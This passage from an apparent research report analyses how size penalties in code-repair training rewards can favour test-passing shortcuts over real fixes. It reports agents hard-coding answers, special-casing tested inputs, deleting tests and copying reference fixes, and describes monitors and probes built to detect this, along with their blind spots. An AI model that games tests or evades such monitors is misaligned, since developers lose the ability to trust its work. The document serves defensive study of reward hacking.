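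In 782 of the 1,948 failures the researchers classified (40%), the repair was in place when the agent declared the job finished but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. Some of these attempts also failed for other reasons. When Fu and colleagues assigned each failure a single cause, short-lived repairs accounted for between 18% of failures for GPT-6 Astra and 33% for Grok 4.7.

It is much less clear how often an agent knowingly substitutes a temporary recovery for a durable repair. Fu and colleagues give this substitution as an example of their most serious category of reward hacking, which also covers other ways of trying to pass the checks instead of making the repair. Of the 2,272 attempts that all four of their judge models scored, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 put none in that category, Gemini 3.8 Flash put 1.0% there and GPT-6 Astra 3.2%. Even by the highest count, these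 attempts were far fewer than the repairs that failed to last, so most of those failures were probably mistakes.

Another test supports that reading. The researchers changed a task so that an outside process restored the database fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 attempts, the agent reported that it had solved the problem. Each time, it had successfully written to the database in the second before the fault came back.

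## When does the penalty pay more for a shortcut than for a fix?

Under a size penalty, a shortcut gets a higher reward than a real fix when the shortcut passes the tests and counts as the smaller change. Both edits then get full credit for correctness, so their rewards differ only in the size penalty, by an amount that depends on the formula. Under *CROCODIL*'s formula, even returning the code unchanged can score higher than a correct fix.

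### Rewards in the electricity example

The reference fix in the electricity example substitutes 45 tokens on six lines, and the shortcut inserts two lines that return −10 for 11 p.m. in November. If both pass every test, they earn these rewards:

| Reward | Reference fix | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (1 for a pass) | 1 | 1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| *CROCODIL* | 0.75 | 0.97 |
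| Ke and colleagues, with an illustrative β of 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

Zhu and colleagues subtract the excess edit distance from 0.1. The reference fix has no excess, so it earns 0.10. The shortcut's excess is −0.112, so it earns 0.1 − (−0.112) = 0.212. A passing repair that is smaller than the reference therefore earns a bonus, which here is more than a third of the 0.30 that separates a correct fix from a failure. If the published formula set negative excess to zero, both edits would earn 0.10.

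The bonus can never exceed the reference fix's own distance. In the researchers' benchmark, reference fixes average 1.63 tokens, or a distance of only 0.017, and in half the tasks the fix is a single token, so no edit could be smaller. The training programs had up to ten faults each, which allowed larger bonuses. A fix like the one in the electricity example, with a distance of 0.150, raises the limit to about nine times the benchmark average.

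In *CROCODIL*, both edits have an execution score of 1, so the reward is the similarity score. The fix is as large as the developer's edit, so its reward is 1/1.33, or 0.75. The shortcut's D is 123 and the developer's is 1,267, a ratio of 0.097, so the shortcut's reward is 1/(1 + 0.33 × 0.097), or 0.97. An edit that matches the developer's exactly loses a quarter of the reward, and the policy can recover it only by changing less than the developer did.

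Ke and colleagues' reward depends on the other attempts. Suppose that seven of eight attempts make the reference fix and one takes the shortcut:

1. The edit costs are 0.15 for each fix and 0.05 for the shortcut. Their mean is 0.1375 and their standard deviation is 0.033.
2. Each fix is 0.38 standard deviations above the mean, and the shortcut is 2.65 below it.
3. The sigmoid turns these values into penalties of 0.593 and 0.066.
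4. With β at 0.5, each fix earns 1 − 0.5 × 0.593, or 0.70, and the shortcut earns 1 − 0.5 × 0.066, or 0.97.

The researchers' best Python run used a β of 0.05 instead of 0.5. The rewards would then be 0.970 and 0.997, and the difference looks negligible.

### How training enlarges a small difference

Ke and colleagues' algorithm normalizes each reward by its group's mean and standard deviation, and the result is called an advantage. An attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. If every attempt passes and the penalty is switched on, each reward is 1 − βP<sub>i</sub>, so the advantage is

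$$A_i = \frac{(1 - \beta P_i) - (1 - \beta \bar{P})}{\beta\, s_P} = \frac{\bar{P} - P_i}{s_P}$$

where P̄ and s<sub>P</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of the penalties. The coefficient β cancels, so a β of 0.05 has the same effect as one of 0.5. These are the advantages in three possible groups of eight, with β at 0.05:

| Group | Each fix | The shortcut | The failure |
|---|---|---|---|
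| 7 fixes, 1 shortcut | −0.38 | +2.65 | |
| 6 fixes, 1 shortcut, 1 failure | +0.37 | +0.45 | −2.64 |
| 7 fixes, 1 failure | +0.38 | | −2.65 |

In the first group, the update makes a correct fix less likely, even though seven of the eight attempts produced one. It promotes the shortcut as strongly as the third group's update suppresses the failure. A shortcut only one line shorter than the fix would give the same result, because the division rescales any gap between two values to the same size.

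But if even one attempt in the group fails, the gap between passing and failing dominates the standard deviation, and the algorithm reinforces fixes and shortcuts almost equally. The distortion is therefore worst on tasks that the policy always passes, which become common as training succeeds. After the best Python run, the model solved 91.2% of the test problems on a single attempt and 93.2% within ten, so it must have passed nearly every time on most problems.

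Zhu and colleagues describe subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the gap between a shortcut and a fix keeps its original size. In a group of 16 with one shortcut and 15 reference fixes, the shortcut has an advantage of +0.105 and each fix has an advantage of −0.007.

### The general condition

All these rewards have two ingredients: a correctness score and a size. For a given positive correctness score, the reward falls as the size grows. If two edits both pass every test, their correctness scores are equal, and so

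$$R(\text{shortcut}) > R(\text{fix}) \iff \text{size}(\text{shortcut}) < \text{size}(\text{fix})$$

The condition doesn't depend on what either edit does to the program or on whether the baseline is the reference fix, the developer's edit or the group's average. Each baseline is the same for both edits, so it affects how much more reward the shorter edit gets but not which edit gets more.

There are exceptions where the reward does not depend on edit size. Under Li and colleagues' target score, two edits that both exceed the cap get the same score. Under Ke and colleagues' reward, all correct attempts get the same reward when too few in the group are correct to trigger the penalty.

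Two edits can also be the same size in lines but not in characters. In the online shop, a policy can repair the refund page by changing one call (24 characters) or by changing the default that 48 other calls rely on (4 characters). Each edit is on one line, so a penalty on lines treats them alike. If *CROCODIL*'s formula measured both edits and the developer had changed the call, changing the call would earn 0.75 and changing the default would earn 0.94. The policy would earn more for changing the default, even though that edit also puts cancelled orders on every packing list.

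The same condition can work against special-casing, since each tested input adds lines. Suppose that several hours in the electricity example have failing tests, and that the policy adds the same two lines for each:

| Failing inputs | Size of the special cases | Reward from Zhu and colleagues (fix: 0.10) | Reward from *CROCODIL* (fix: 0.75) | Edit cost in Ke and colleagues (fix: 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
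| 1 | 2 lines | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 4 lines | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 6 lines | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 8 lines | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 10 lines | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

The fix earns more reward than the shortcut once the tests cover four inputs under two of the rules, or five under the other. So a few varied tests are enough to make the penalty discourage this shortcut. A policy could keep the shortcut ahead for more inputs by using one condition to cover several hours that share an answer.

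### Shortcuts that sometimes fail

Suppose the grader has extra tests that catch the shortcut on a fraction h of tasks, while the fix always passes. If the reward depends only on correctness, the fix has the higher expected reward whenever h is above zero. With a size penalty, h has to be large enough to offset the fix's larger penalty.

Under Zhu and colleagues' rule, the shortcut receives a reward of 0.212 when it passes and −0.2 when it fails. If it fails with probability h, its expected reward is 0.212 − 0.412h, which is lower than the fix's 0.10 only when h exceeds 27%.

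Under Ke and colleagues' rule, one shortcut among seven fixes has an advantage of +2.65 if it passes and −2.65 if it fails (see the table of advantages). On average, the updates therefore favour the shortcut if the tests catch it on fewer than half of the tasks.

*CROCODIL* also gives credit for passing some of the tests. Suppose two tests fail at first, one for 10 p.m. and one for 11 p.m., and the shortcut passes only the second. It gets 0.2 for compiling, 0.4 for passing the old tests and 0.2 for passing half of the new ones, for an execution score of 0.8. Multiplying by its similarity score of 0.97 gives a reward of about 0.78, still more than the complete fix's 0.75. In this example, a two-line shortcut earns a higher reward than the fix whenever it passes more than 44% of the new tests.

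### Doing nothing

The smallest possible edit, leaving the code unchanged, fails under Ke and colleagues' rule and earns 0, which is always less than a correct repair earns.

Under Zhu and colleagues' rule, leaving the bug alone earns −0.2, the same as a correct repair with an excess of 0.3. In the electricity example, a repair with that excess substitutes 135 tokens instead of 45. When the planted fault was in the bounds of a slice, such as `x[a:b]`, leading models solved 87.4% of the tasks, but their passing repairs had an average excess of 0.353. The rule would give a repair with that excess −0.25, so a policy that could fix the bug only that way would earn more by leaving it alone.

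The fixed score for failures discourages the model from leaving programs unchanged. In the researchers' experiments, a reward for small edits alone worked nearly as well, presumably because failed attempts still earned −0.2. If the reward had ignored the tests, the best strategy would have been to return every program unchanged.

*CROCODIL* treats inaction more generously. An unchanged function has a similarity score of almost exactly 1. If it still compiles and passes the tests it passed before, its execution score is 0.2 + 0.4, so it earns 0.6 without doing any of the task. A fully correct edit earns less than that when

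$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.33\,\dfrac{D_m}{D_h}} < 0.6, \qquad \text{that is, when } \frac{D_m}{D_h} > 2.02$$

An edit reaches this ratio quickly because D multiplies characters by lines. In the electricity example, the developer changed 180 characters on six lines. A correct fix that changes 255 characters on nine lines has a D of 2,560 and earns 0.60, no more than returning the function unchanged.

An attempted fix may also fail. Suppose an attempt is as large as the developer's edit and either passes every test or doesn't compile. Its reward is then either 0.75 or 0, so it needs an 80% chance of success for its expected reward to match a guaranteed 0.6. Before training, Olmo 3 7B passed every test on only 12 to 24% of the tasks, depending on which model had written the code.

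In practice, doing nothing earns much less than 0.6 on average, because many unchanged functions don't compile. They probably refer to names or types that have changed, since the rest of the developer's change is already in place. About 32% of the functions that the trained model returned unchanged compiled, with rates from 19% to 37% depending on who had written them. At the overall rate, leaving a function alone earns at most about 0.19 on average, and an attempt needs only about a one-in-four chance of success to match it.

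A weak model may still take this shortcut. The trained model returned the function unchanged in 19.94% of its outputs, all of which failed because *CROCODIL* keeps only tasks in which the original function fails at least one of the new tests. *CROCODIL* attributes these outputs to the model becoming more likely to leave code unchanged when it couldn't work out how to make the edit.

The test results fit that explanation. On code by Claude Haiku 4.5, the untouched functions passed 18.6% of their tests on average, and the same functions passed 14.5% after the untrained model edited them, so the trained model lost little by not trying to fix them. The exception was code that Olmo 3 7B had written itself. Those functions passed 3.7% untouched and 16.7% after the untrained model's edits, but that comparison covers only 18 tasks.

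The trained model also made incomplete edits, especially when a name had changed and the function had to use the new one. In one task, it had to replace the error type `LexError` with `Reject`. The untrained model did this and passed, but the trained model kept `LexError` and made an unrelated change to which characters the function skips.

In Rust, code with an unfinished rename often doesn't compile, so it gets no reward. The formula therefore gives the policy no incentive to skip such a rename. More probably, the model learned a general reluctance to edit from tasks where editing less did increase the reward, and applied it to tasks where it didn't.

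### Incomplete fixes

A shorter edit that passes the tests may also be a genuine but incomplete repair. Suppose a function of 100 tokens has two one-token faults and the tests detect only one. Under Zhu and colleagues' rule, repairing both earns 0.10 and repairing only the detected one earns 0.11. With a reward for correctness alone, both edits would earn the same.

The penalty could reward a shortcut more than a fix in the researchers' own data. They kept a damaged program if it failed its tests, which doesn't guarantee that each planted fault causes a failure. Faults that don't cause failures may explain some of the 8.5% of passing repairs that were smaller than the reference fix.

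The penalty is probably not the main cause of those small repairs. The 8.5% figure combines four training methods. One of them trained the model to reproduce reference fixes, with no reward, and 21.3% of its passing repairs were smaller than the reference. The rate was about 6% for the other three methods combined, which include reinforcement learning with the size penalty. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the imitating model passed far fewer tasks, and those may have been unusual.

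### When the shortest edit is the real fix

For many bugs, the condition favours the real fix. In the earlier price-adding function, the fix deletes two tokens, while `if n == 2: return 5` adds seven. Under Zhu and colleagues' rule, the fix earns 0.10 and the special case about −0.05. A reward for correctness alone would score the two edits equally.

Rajan's results are the best evidence that this matters for real bugs. Of 91 passing patches, 28 were the reference fix, although the model was trying not to solve the problem. When the model had seen part of the fix, labelled as the answer to avoid, only 6 of 141 passing patches were the reference fix. The model could usually avoid the fix once it knew what it was, but otherwise it often produced it by accident, and it named one of these patches "minimal true fix".

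The result shows that on tasks with small fixes, the real fix is often among the easiest ways to pass. But the model wasn't under any pressure to be brief, so the result doesn't show what a size penalty would do. Of the 91 patches, 63 differed from the reference, and a penalty would favour the shortest of them.

Penalizing large edits may also improve how a policy repairs code. A policy usually has to find the bug to pass with a small edit, but it can pass with a rewrite without locating the bug. In one repair that Ke and colleagues examined in detail, the model trained with the penalty attended much more to the faulty lines than the model trained without it. Across the Python test set, the penalty raised the share of correct repairs from 89.8% to 91.2%.

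*CROCODIL* gives an example of a similar benefit. A function had to recognize one more kind of processor, which takes one extra branch. The untrained model also invented a type definition with invalid syntax, so the code didn't compile. The trained model added only the branch.

The penalty therefore favors the real fix only when it is shorter than the shortest shortcut. In the electricity example, a special case for one input takes about a dozen tokens. Fixes of one or two tokens are much shorter, so the penalty favors the real fix in nearly all of Zhu and colleagues' benchmark. Fixes that cover several lines are often longer than the shortest shortcut, unless the tests are varied enough that special-casing them takes even more code.

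### Whether training follows the incentive

These calculations show which edit earns more reward if a policy tries both, but not how often the policy would try the shortcut. Training can't reinforce an edit the policy never tries.

A policy is more likely to special-case an input if it can see the tests. Ke and colleagues' training prompt contains the problem description and the faulty code but not the tests, so the policy would have to guess the tested inputs or take them from examples in the description. *CROCODIL*'s prompt includes the rest of the developer's change, which can contain new tests. An agent working on a whole project can normally read any test the grader hasn't hidden.

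Shortcuts of this kind appear in data that trainers have selected by test results alone. Among the attempts used to train an open coding agent, Rajan found a patch that checks for the exact path that the test uses and skips it. The selection used no size penalty.

Zhu et al. and Ke et al. both trained models with and without a size term, but neither team counted shortcuts. The extra reward for shortcuts therefore follows from the formulas, but these experiments did not measure its effect on what models learn.

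The nearest result concerns accuracy. In one setting, with a β of 0.2, Ke and colleagues applied the penalty once half of a group's attempts were correct. The trained model repaired 85.1% of the Python problems, down from 86.3% before training. Some of the lost repairs could have been edits too small to fix the bug, but a lower pass rate doesn't distinguish these from ordinary mistakes.

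## How can these edits be found?

A trainer can look for these edits in the list of changed files, in the program's behaviour, or in the record of what the agent did. Checking file names costs almost nothing, while having another model study a single attempt in depth can cost several dollars. One check uses a probe, a small program that runs two versions of the code on the same inputs and compares the results.

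The table shows which checks would flag five small edits from earlier examples. The snapshot column covers only changes that the submission leaves out.

| Edit | File names | Clean copy | Snapshots | Varied inputs | Probe against the reference fix | Recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-line file that rewrites pytest's results | Yes | No | No | Only if they run outside pytest | Yes | Yes |
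| Special case for 11 p.m. in November | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Line added to an installed package | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, on a clean copy | Yes |
| `REQUIRE_SIGNATURE` set to `False` | Only if the settings file is listed | No | No | No | If it sends an unsigned order | If the reviewer sees why it matters |
| New default for `include_cancelled` | No | No | No | No | If it relies on the default | If the reviewer sees why it matters |

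### Flagging files by name

The easiest check to run compares the names of the changed files with a list. Any change to a test, a test runner's settings, a build file or a list of dependencies goes to a reviewer, even if it is one character long. The list could include the targets of tampering described in *The Verification Horizon*: `pytest.ini` and `tox.ini`, settings for automated builds, dependency versions, saved snapshots and expected outputs.

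A check on file names misses every shortcut in ordinary code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three commercial coding agents on 154 programming problems in folders where the agents could edit the tests. Only Gemini CLI changed the test files, and its solutions in those cases were correct. It mostly deleted the test script after passing, probably because training had taught it to clean up. On nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, Codex hard-coded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. The check would have flagged none of these.

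The agents ran on 2025 models, so the rates are out of date. But correct solutions also set off alarms, so a flag is a reason to look closer, not proof of cheating.

### Rerunning on a clean copy

Rerunning the tests on a clean copy reveals only changes made outside the submission. These changes can make an attempt pass in the agent's container but fail on the copy.

The rerun can also include tests that the reward left out. SWE-bench normally runs only the test files that the developer's change touched. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) ran all the test files on patches that had passed, taken from three repair systems, and 7.8% of them failed. A full run could catch the online shop's new default if any of the 48 affected callers has a test.

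*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that such a run would have caught. The task was to make Navidrome, a music server, store the locations of album artwork in its database. GPT-5.6 Sol added the field to the program but not the column to the database. The benchmark ran only one test, which didn't use the database, and the patch passed. The project's own storage tests failed with an error about the missing column.

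### Comparing snapshots

Comparing snapshots of the container taken before and after the agent works reveals changes that Git ignores. Each snapshot stores a hash for every file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. The hash changes if even one character in the file changes. A snapshot can also list installed packages, environment variables, running services and database contents.

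Whether a before-and-after comparison reveals an edit depends on its level of detail. In the theatre example, a list of packages and versions would look the same before and after the policy's edit, but the hash of the edited file would differ.

Running tests also creates logs, caches and compiled files, so a raw comparison shows many harmless differences. A trainer can run the same tests in an untouched container and ignore whatever changes there too. Some of the remaining differences come from ordinary work, such as installing a package the task needs. A comparison also misses anything the agent changed and then restored.

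If nobody saved the final state, a checker can sometimes rebuild it by replaying the agent's recorded actions. Rajan did this for 147 passing attempts at Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and 142 of them passed again. Further checks found four wrong solutions among the 142. One, a program for drawing random samples, failed on skewed distributions, but the grader had tested it only on a symmetrical one.

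### Varying the inputs that a condition names

Special cases often contain the input values they check for. In the electricity example, the added condition contains the numbers 11 and 23, so a checker can try nearby months and hours. If the answer changes only at the tested hour, the condition is suspicious. A real tariff may also change at 11 p.m., so somebody still has to compare the answers with the tariff.

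Rajan found several patches that this method would expose:

| What the patch does | What to vary |
|---|---|
| Applies the fix only when one of two named test functions is on the call stack, the list of functions now running | The name of the calling function |
| Sets up a secure database connection only for the certificate file named in the test | The file name |
| Returns the test's expected bytes whatever the input contains | The contents |
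| Makes a security option reject only the two arguments that the tests use | The argument |
| Recognizes the tests' random seeds and looks up the answers in a table | The seed |

The first four edits came from models that Rajan had asked to cheat. The patch that recognizes seeds was in data that trainers had used for a real coding agent.

The code doesn't always show which input to vary. In another case from Yao and colleagues, a function for the Open Library website had to move readers' notes between book records and count the notes it couldn't move because of a conflict. The test had one conflicting note, and GPT-5.6 Sol's patch always returned 1. A test with two or more would show that the count is hard-coded. Yao and colleagues don't treat the patch as proof of deliberate cheating, because the task's example mentioned "one failure".

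Hidden tests run the code on different inputs and don't examine the patch itself. Gabor and colleagues held back up to ten tests per problem. On the problems with sound tests, nine solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Four of these were honest attempts that, for example, ran too slowly or missed an edge case. Three of Claude Code's solutions passed every test, including the hidden ones, with a method that doesn't work in general.

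None of this helps much with a flipped setting or a changed default, because those edits add no condition. Finding them requires an input that triggers the altered behaviour, such as an unsigned order.

### Probes against the reference fix

With a reference fix, a checker can compare its output with that of the patch being checked on any input. Wang, Pradel and Liu automated this comparison in a tool called PatchDiff. It finds functions that lead to the changed code, shows a language model both patches, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other.

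One example is a small edit that disables a check. SymPy, a mathematics library, sometimes rejected ordinary points with an error about imaginary coordinates when the user had switched off automatic evaluation. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. A repair system instead put `if evaluate:` in front of the check, so that it no longer ran when evaluation was off. This patch passed the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff's test created a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the developers' fix rejected and the repair system's patch allowed.

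Rajan built on this method in an audit first published in June 2026 and revised that November. It compares patches in four steps:

1. A program compares the changed lines of the patch with those of the reference fix, ignoring spacing and comments. If they match, the patch is the reference fix.
2. Otherwise, Claude Opus 5.5 reads the issue and both patches. It writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks the inputs that the issue describes.
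3. The script runs twice on the reference fix. Inputs that give different results in the two runs don't count, which removes most random variation.
4. The script runs on the patch. Any remaining difference shows that the two versions behave differently.

A probe can prove a difference but not equivalence, since it tries only a few inputs.

### How often tests accept a wrong patch

The audit first measured how easily a model could pass SWE-bench Verified's tests without solving the task, using 49 tasks from Django and the astronomy library Astropy. The attacking model received the issue, the tests it had to pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, labelled as the answer to avoid. It proposed up to three patches per task, and the benchmark's grader ran those that the model rated with fairly high confidence. A task counted as hackable if a patch passed its tests but behaved differently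 from the reference fix on any probe input.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable tasks where the difference is on a case in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference excerpt, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests. A policy in training wouldn't normally have access to the reference fix, so the 32.0% rate is more relevant to it than the 57.8% rate. The last column is the safer measure of harm, because a patch that differs only on other inputs may be a valid alternative.

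The June version reported that Claude Sonnet 4 could hack 28.6% of the tasks. It had no comparison with the reference fix, and on three of the 14 tasks it counted as hackable, the attacker had passed only by writing the real fix.

### Wrong fixes in training data

Rajan then looked for wrong fixes that trainers had already used. The data consisted of recorded attempts used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. Each attempt was in the data because its patch had passed the tests. From the patches whose text differed from the reference fix, Rajan took one per task in 12 projects, and the probes gave a result for 873:

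| Result | Patches | Share of the 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Different from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Different on a case that the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Of those 169, judged wrong | 60 | 6.9% |
| Of those 169, judged harmless | 91 | 10.4% |
| Of those 169, unclear | 18 | 2.1% |

The harmless differences were mostly in ordering, formatting or random draws. In 15 harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did. The share of wrong fixes in the whole data set is probably a little below 6.9%, because the sample left out patches identical to the reference.

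Language models made all these judgements. A second model also labelled 56 of the 60 fixes wrong, along with 32 others, so the estimated share of wrong fixes ranges from 6.4% (both models agree) to 10.5% (either model labels the fix wrong). For 55 of the 60, there is also a test that the reference fix passes and the patch fails, which is firmer evidence. The same method found a share of 5.4% in R2E-Gym, another public training set.

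The audit also shows that a model's judgment is a poor substitute for running the code. Rajan had a model write tests to block the wrong patches from the attacks, and a judge model predict whether each test would work. Running the tests gave a clear result for 61 of those the judge had approved, and the judge was wrong about 30 of them. Some tests also rejected the reference fix, and others accepted both patches. Even after a filter removed tests that rejected the reference fix, the judge was wrong in 16 of 42 cases.

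Rajan's own code had two bugs that raised no error, and either could make an honest patch look wrong. The program that extracted patches from the training data dropped newly created source files, so the probes ran incomplete patches. This affected five of the 873 patches, and after a rerun two of the five still differed from the reference on a case in the issue. Another script applied the parts of a patch that fitted, discarded the rest and ran the tests.

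### A deeper search for each attempt

In Yao and colleagues' system, TestJack (October 2026), an agent investigates each passing attempt. It sets up three copies of the project: one with the attempt's patch, one with the reference fix and one with neither. It turns the task description into a checklist, looks for new code that the tests never run, and searches for special cases and tampering. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that the reference fix must pass and the attempt must fail. A second agent then rejects any test that goes beyond the task description.

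TestJack refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts, or 34.4%. The rate ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, although the SWE-Marathon figure covers only 28 attempts. These figures include every kind of unmet requirement, so they don't show how many attempts took a shortcut.

The reported costs imply that a full TestJack audit costs about $9 per attempt on the three benchmarks where Yao and colleagues made the comparison, while Rajan's probes of the training data cost about five cents per patch. A lighter version of TestJack investigates a few attempts per task and reruns the resulting tests on the others. It found 72.4% of the faulty attempts that the full audit found, for 15.4% of the cost, but the full audit confirmed only about half of the attempts it marked as faulty.

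### False alarms

A patch can behave differently from the reference fix and still be correct. Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 patches that behaved differently from the reference and judged only 28.6% to be certainly wrong.

The measured error rate can depend greatly on how strictly a checker confirms that a difference is an error. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, TestJack refuted 43.5% of passing attempts. On a later version of the benchmark, Rajan found that a similar share, 40% of 1,344 passing patches, differed from the reference on a stated requirement. Two model reviews and a stricter third one reduced the 542 differences to 12 confirmed errors, or 0.9% of the patches. The studies used different models and attempts, but much of the gap between 43.5% and 0.9% probably comes from deciding which differences matter. Rajan describes the 0.9% as a minimum.

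Vague task descriptions cause some of the disagreement. In one DeepSWE task, a new property had to show whether a text window was following the latest output, but the description didn't define its value when automatic scrolling was off. All 30 attempts that Yao and colleagues checked used one reasonable meaning, while the reference fix used the other.

Under TestJack's rule for such cases, the description is at fault if most models skip a requirement that it doesn't state. Yao and colleagues point out that this rule can mislead because models may skip a clear requirement if tests don't reward it or their instructions ask for minimal changes. A size penalty could have the same effect, and the description would then be blamed for omissions that the penalty caused.

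False alarms matter more when shortcuts are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 passing attempts contain a shortcut, and that a check catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of honest attempts. It flags 90 shortcuts and 495 honest attempts, so only about 15% of the flagged attempts contain a shortcut. A check that takes little compute and has this error rate is useful for choosing which attempts to examine more closely, but it would be a poor basis for withholding reward.

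### Reviewing the agent's actions

A record of the agent's actions can reveal a change missing from the diff, such as an edit that a command made to a package. It can also show how the agent reached an ordinary-looking fix. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,810 passing attempts. A simple program first searched each record for signs such as use of the project's history or files related to grading. A language model then judged the attempt, and a second model challenged the verdict.

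An attempt counted as a violation only if the record showed a specific way of cheating, a deliberate choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. This rule separates cheating from honest work that passed because the tests were weak. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Fable 5 had violations on 73% of the tasks compared, Claude Fable 5.1 on 11% and GPT-6 Astra on none. In many of the violations, the model found the reference solution in the project's history.

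The judges' accuracy on difficult cases is uncertain. Two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts and agreed on 31. The judges gave the same labels as the researchers on all 31, but these were presumably the easier cases.

A reviewer can also examine one edit at a time, so that a two-line special case doesn't get lost in a long diff. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes a judge that labelled 166 separate edits, including shell commands that wrote to files, with categories such as special-casing, inspecting the tests and changing the tests. All the edits came from attempts already known to contain a hack, so the results don't show how often the judge would flag attempts without one.

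*The Verification Horizon* describes a monitor that the Qwen Team used during training. It logged commands, network access, Git operations, opened and edited files, and the final patch. It then searched these records for known patterns, such as looking up the original fix online, and a match reduced the reward. A reviewing model regularly examined new attempts, and the team added any recurring tricks to the monitor's patterns.

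The team compared a model trained with the monitor with one trained without it, on three versions of SWE-bench:

| Average share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without triggering it | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell, but many more of the passes looked clean. However, the clean label came from the monitor itself, so a model that had learned a trick outside the monitor's patterns would look clean too. The patterns the team describes also mostly concern finding existing solutions, so the results provide little evidence about how well a monitor catches a flipped setting or a deleted check.

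### Are small patches harder to judge?

Language models can judge short, self-contained programs well. In Gabor and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 caught all 12 clear cases of cheating, though that is a small sample, and raised one false alarm. Judging a patch to a large project is harder because its effect depends on code outside the patch.

In *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge patches in groups of four. They gave it the issue and the patches but not the rest of the project, and it judged 72.2% of 1,340 patches correctly. Its accuracy "generally appears to be positively correlated" with the number of edited lines. The researchers suggest that longer patches give the model more to compare, and they advise against using its judgments to reward extremely short patches.

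This is weak evidence that small shortcuts are harder to spot. The researchers describe a trend in a graph, but they give no coefficient and don't adjust for task difficulty. They also used test results as the right answers, so if a one-line shortcut passed the tests, the model was marked right for accepting it. The explanation still seems plausible for an edit such as `True` to `False`, where nearly everything that matters is outside the diff. A judge that can open the surrounding code and run it should have less trouble.

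### When there is no reference fix

Many real tasks have no known correct change to compare an edit against, but a trainer still has the original program. A probe can run the original and edited versions side by side and list every difference in behavior. The task calls for some of these differences, so a reviewer has to compare them with the request. Differences unrelated to the request are the most suspicious.

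Training also produces several attempts at each task, and a probe can compare them. If seven attempts repair the electricity tariff and one special-cases 11 p.m., its answer will differ from the others' at 10 p.m. The disagreement shows where to look but not which answer is right, since most attempts could share the same shortcut. Xu and colleagues found that models tended to accept too many wrong patches when judging them one at a time, and were more accurate when judging them in groups. Accuracy approached 90% when the patches in a group were very similar or very different.

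If every attempt makes the same harmful edit, comparing the attempts with each other won't reveal it, but comparing any of them with the original program still could. In the payment service, the original program rejects an unsigned order and the edited one accepts it. Unless the task was to accept unsigned orders, that difference is enough reason for a reviewer to check the edit, even though it changes only one token.

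## How can the reward be changed to stop paying for them?

A trainer can change how the reward counts size, what it counts, or how it decides that an attempt is correct. Each change stops some harmful small edits but misses others, and also lowers the reward for some honest work.

| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Give no bonus for edits smaller than the reference fix | Inference from the formulas |
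| Deduct for size only after withheld tests pass | Trainers have used the parts, but the combination is an inference |
| Charge a fixed penalty for editing tests, settings or build files, or require permission | Trainers have used fixed penalties against related kinds of cheating |
| Penalize or discard attempts that a monitor flags | Tested in training |
| Repair the grader | Tested against finished models, not in training |
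| Count changes outside the diff | Inference |
| Penalize changed behaviour instead of changed text | Trainers have used a partial version |
| Reward similarity to the reference fix | Used in training |

### No bonus below the reference size

Zhu and colleagues subtract the excess edit distance, so a passing edit smaller than the reference fix earns a bonus. Treating a negative excess as zero removes it:

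$$r(M) = 0.1 - \max(0,\; e(M)) \quad \text{if } M \text{ passes the tests}$$

Suppose another honest repair of the electricity function substitutes 60 tokens, while the reference fix substitutes 45. Its distance is 60/300, or 0.20, so its excess is 0.05.

| Rule | Reference fix | Longer honest fix | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| No bonus below the reference size | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
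| No bonus, and the first 0.05 of excess is free | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The shortcut now gets the same reward as the exact fix but still gets more than the longer genuine fix. Exempting a small number of edits from the penalty removes that advantage too, but it also lets the policy change 15 unnecessary tokens in a 300-token function.

Under the published formula, extra tests had to catch the shortcut on more than 27% of tasks before the reference fix had the higher expected reward. Without the bonus, the two tie, so any detection rate above zero is enough. For the longer fix, the tests need to catch the shortcut on more than about 17% of tasks.

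With the same change, *CROCODIL* would treat every edit smaller than the developer's as if it were the same size as the developer's. The reference fix and the shortcut would both earn 0.75. Returning a function unchanged would earn at most 0.45 instead of 0.60. A correct edit could therefore have 3.7 times the developer's D, rather than twice, before returning the function unchanged earned a higher reward.

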